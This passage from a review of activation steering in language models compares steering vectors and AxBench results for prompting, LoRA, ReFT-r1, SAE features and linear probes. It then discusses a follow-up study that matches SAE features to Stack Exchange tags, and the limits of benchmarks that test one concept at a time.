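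The seven kinds of prompt gave vectors with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, and the vectors' average performance was much the same. They tended to succeed and fail on the same data sets, but often succeeded on different questions within a data set, and for some pairs of vectors the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. The vectors therefore had different effects despite their similar averages, so they were not equivalent in the way Venkatesh and Kurapath describe. An average effect, which belongs to the second level of the causal ladder, does not determine what would happen to a particular input.

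### Comparisons with prompting and supervised steering

Larger benchmarks compare steering methods by whether they make a model write about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

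The group also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept. The detection score in the table is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a small trained change to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
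| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes detect concepts about as well as any method in the table but are the worst at steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. These results are the clearest evidence that how well a method detects concepts is a poor predictor of how well it steers the model. ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, came closest to the methods that retrain the model.

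Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the automatic descriptions of their features, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up by matching GemmaScope SAE features to tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched a feature to a tag if the feature was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They then removed features that seemed to have little influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each.

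On the AxBench scale, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though less well than prompting. Features chosen without checking their influence on the output did almost as well, which is surprising given AxBench's result for features chosen with labels. The level of sparsity also made little difference.

However, the two studies measure different things. AxBench starts from a list of concepts and tests whether an SAE can steer the model towards each one. Jørgensen and Hansen start from the SAE's features and keep those with the best-fitting labels. Their labels, such as "baseball", are also simpler, and prompting scored higher on them too. They have shown that an SAE contains some good steering vectors and that researchers can find them using labelled data. But a researcher who wants a particular concept may still not find a feature for it, and a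 researcher without labelled data can't search this way.

Mueller and colleagues cite the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods on known concepts, as further evidence, alongside AxBench, that SAEs generally do worse than simple supervised methods. They also point out that both benchmarks consider one concept at a time. A baseball vector that also made every answer more informal would score just as well on AxBench, as long as the answers stayed fluent and followed the instructions. SSAEs are mainly meant to change one concept without changing others. AxBench does not include them, and its scores would not show whether they do this.
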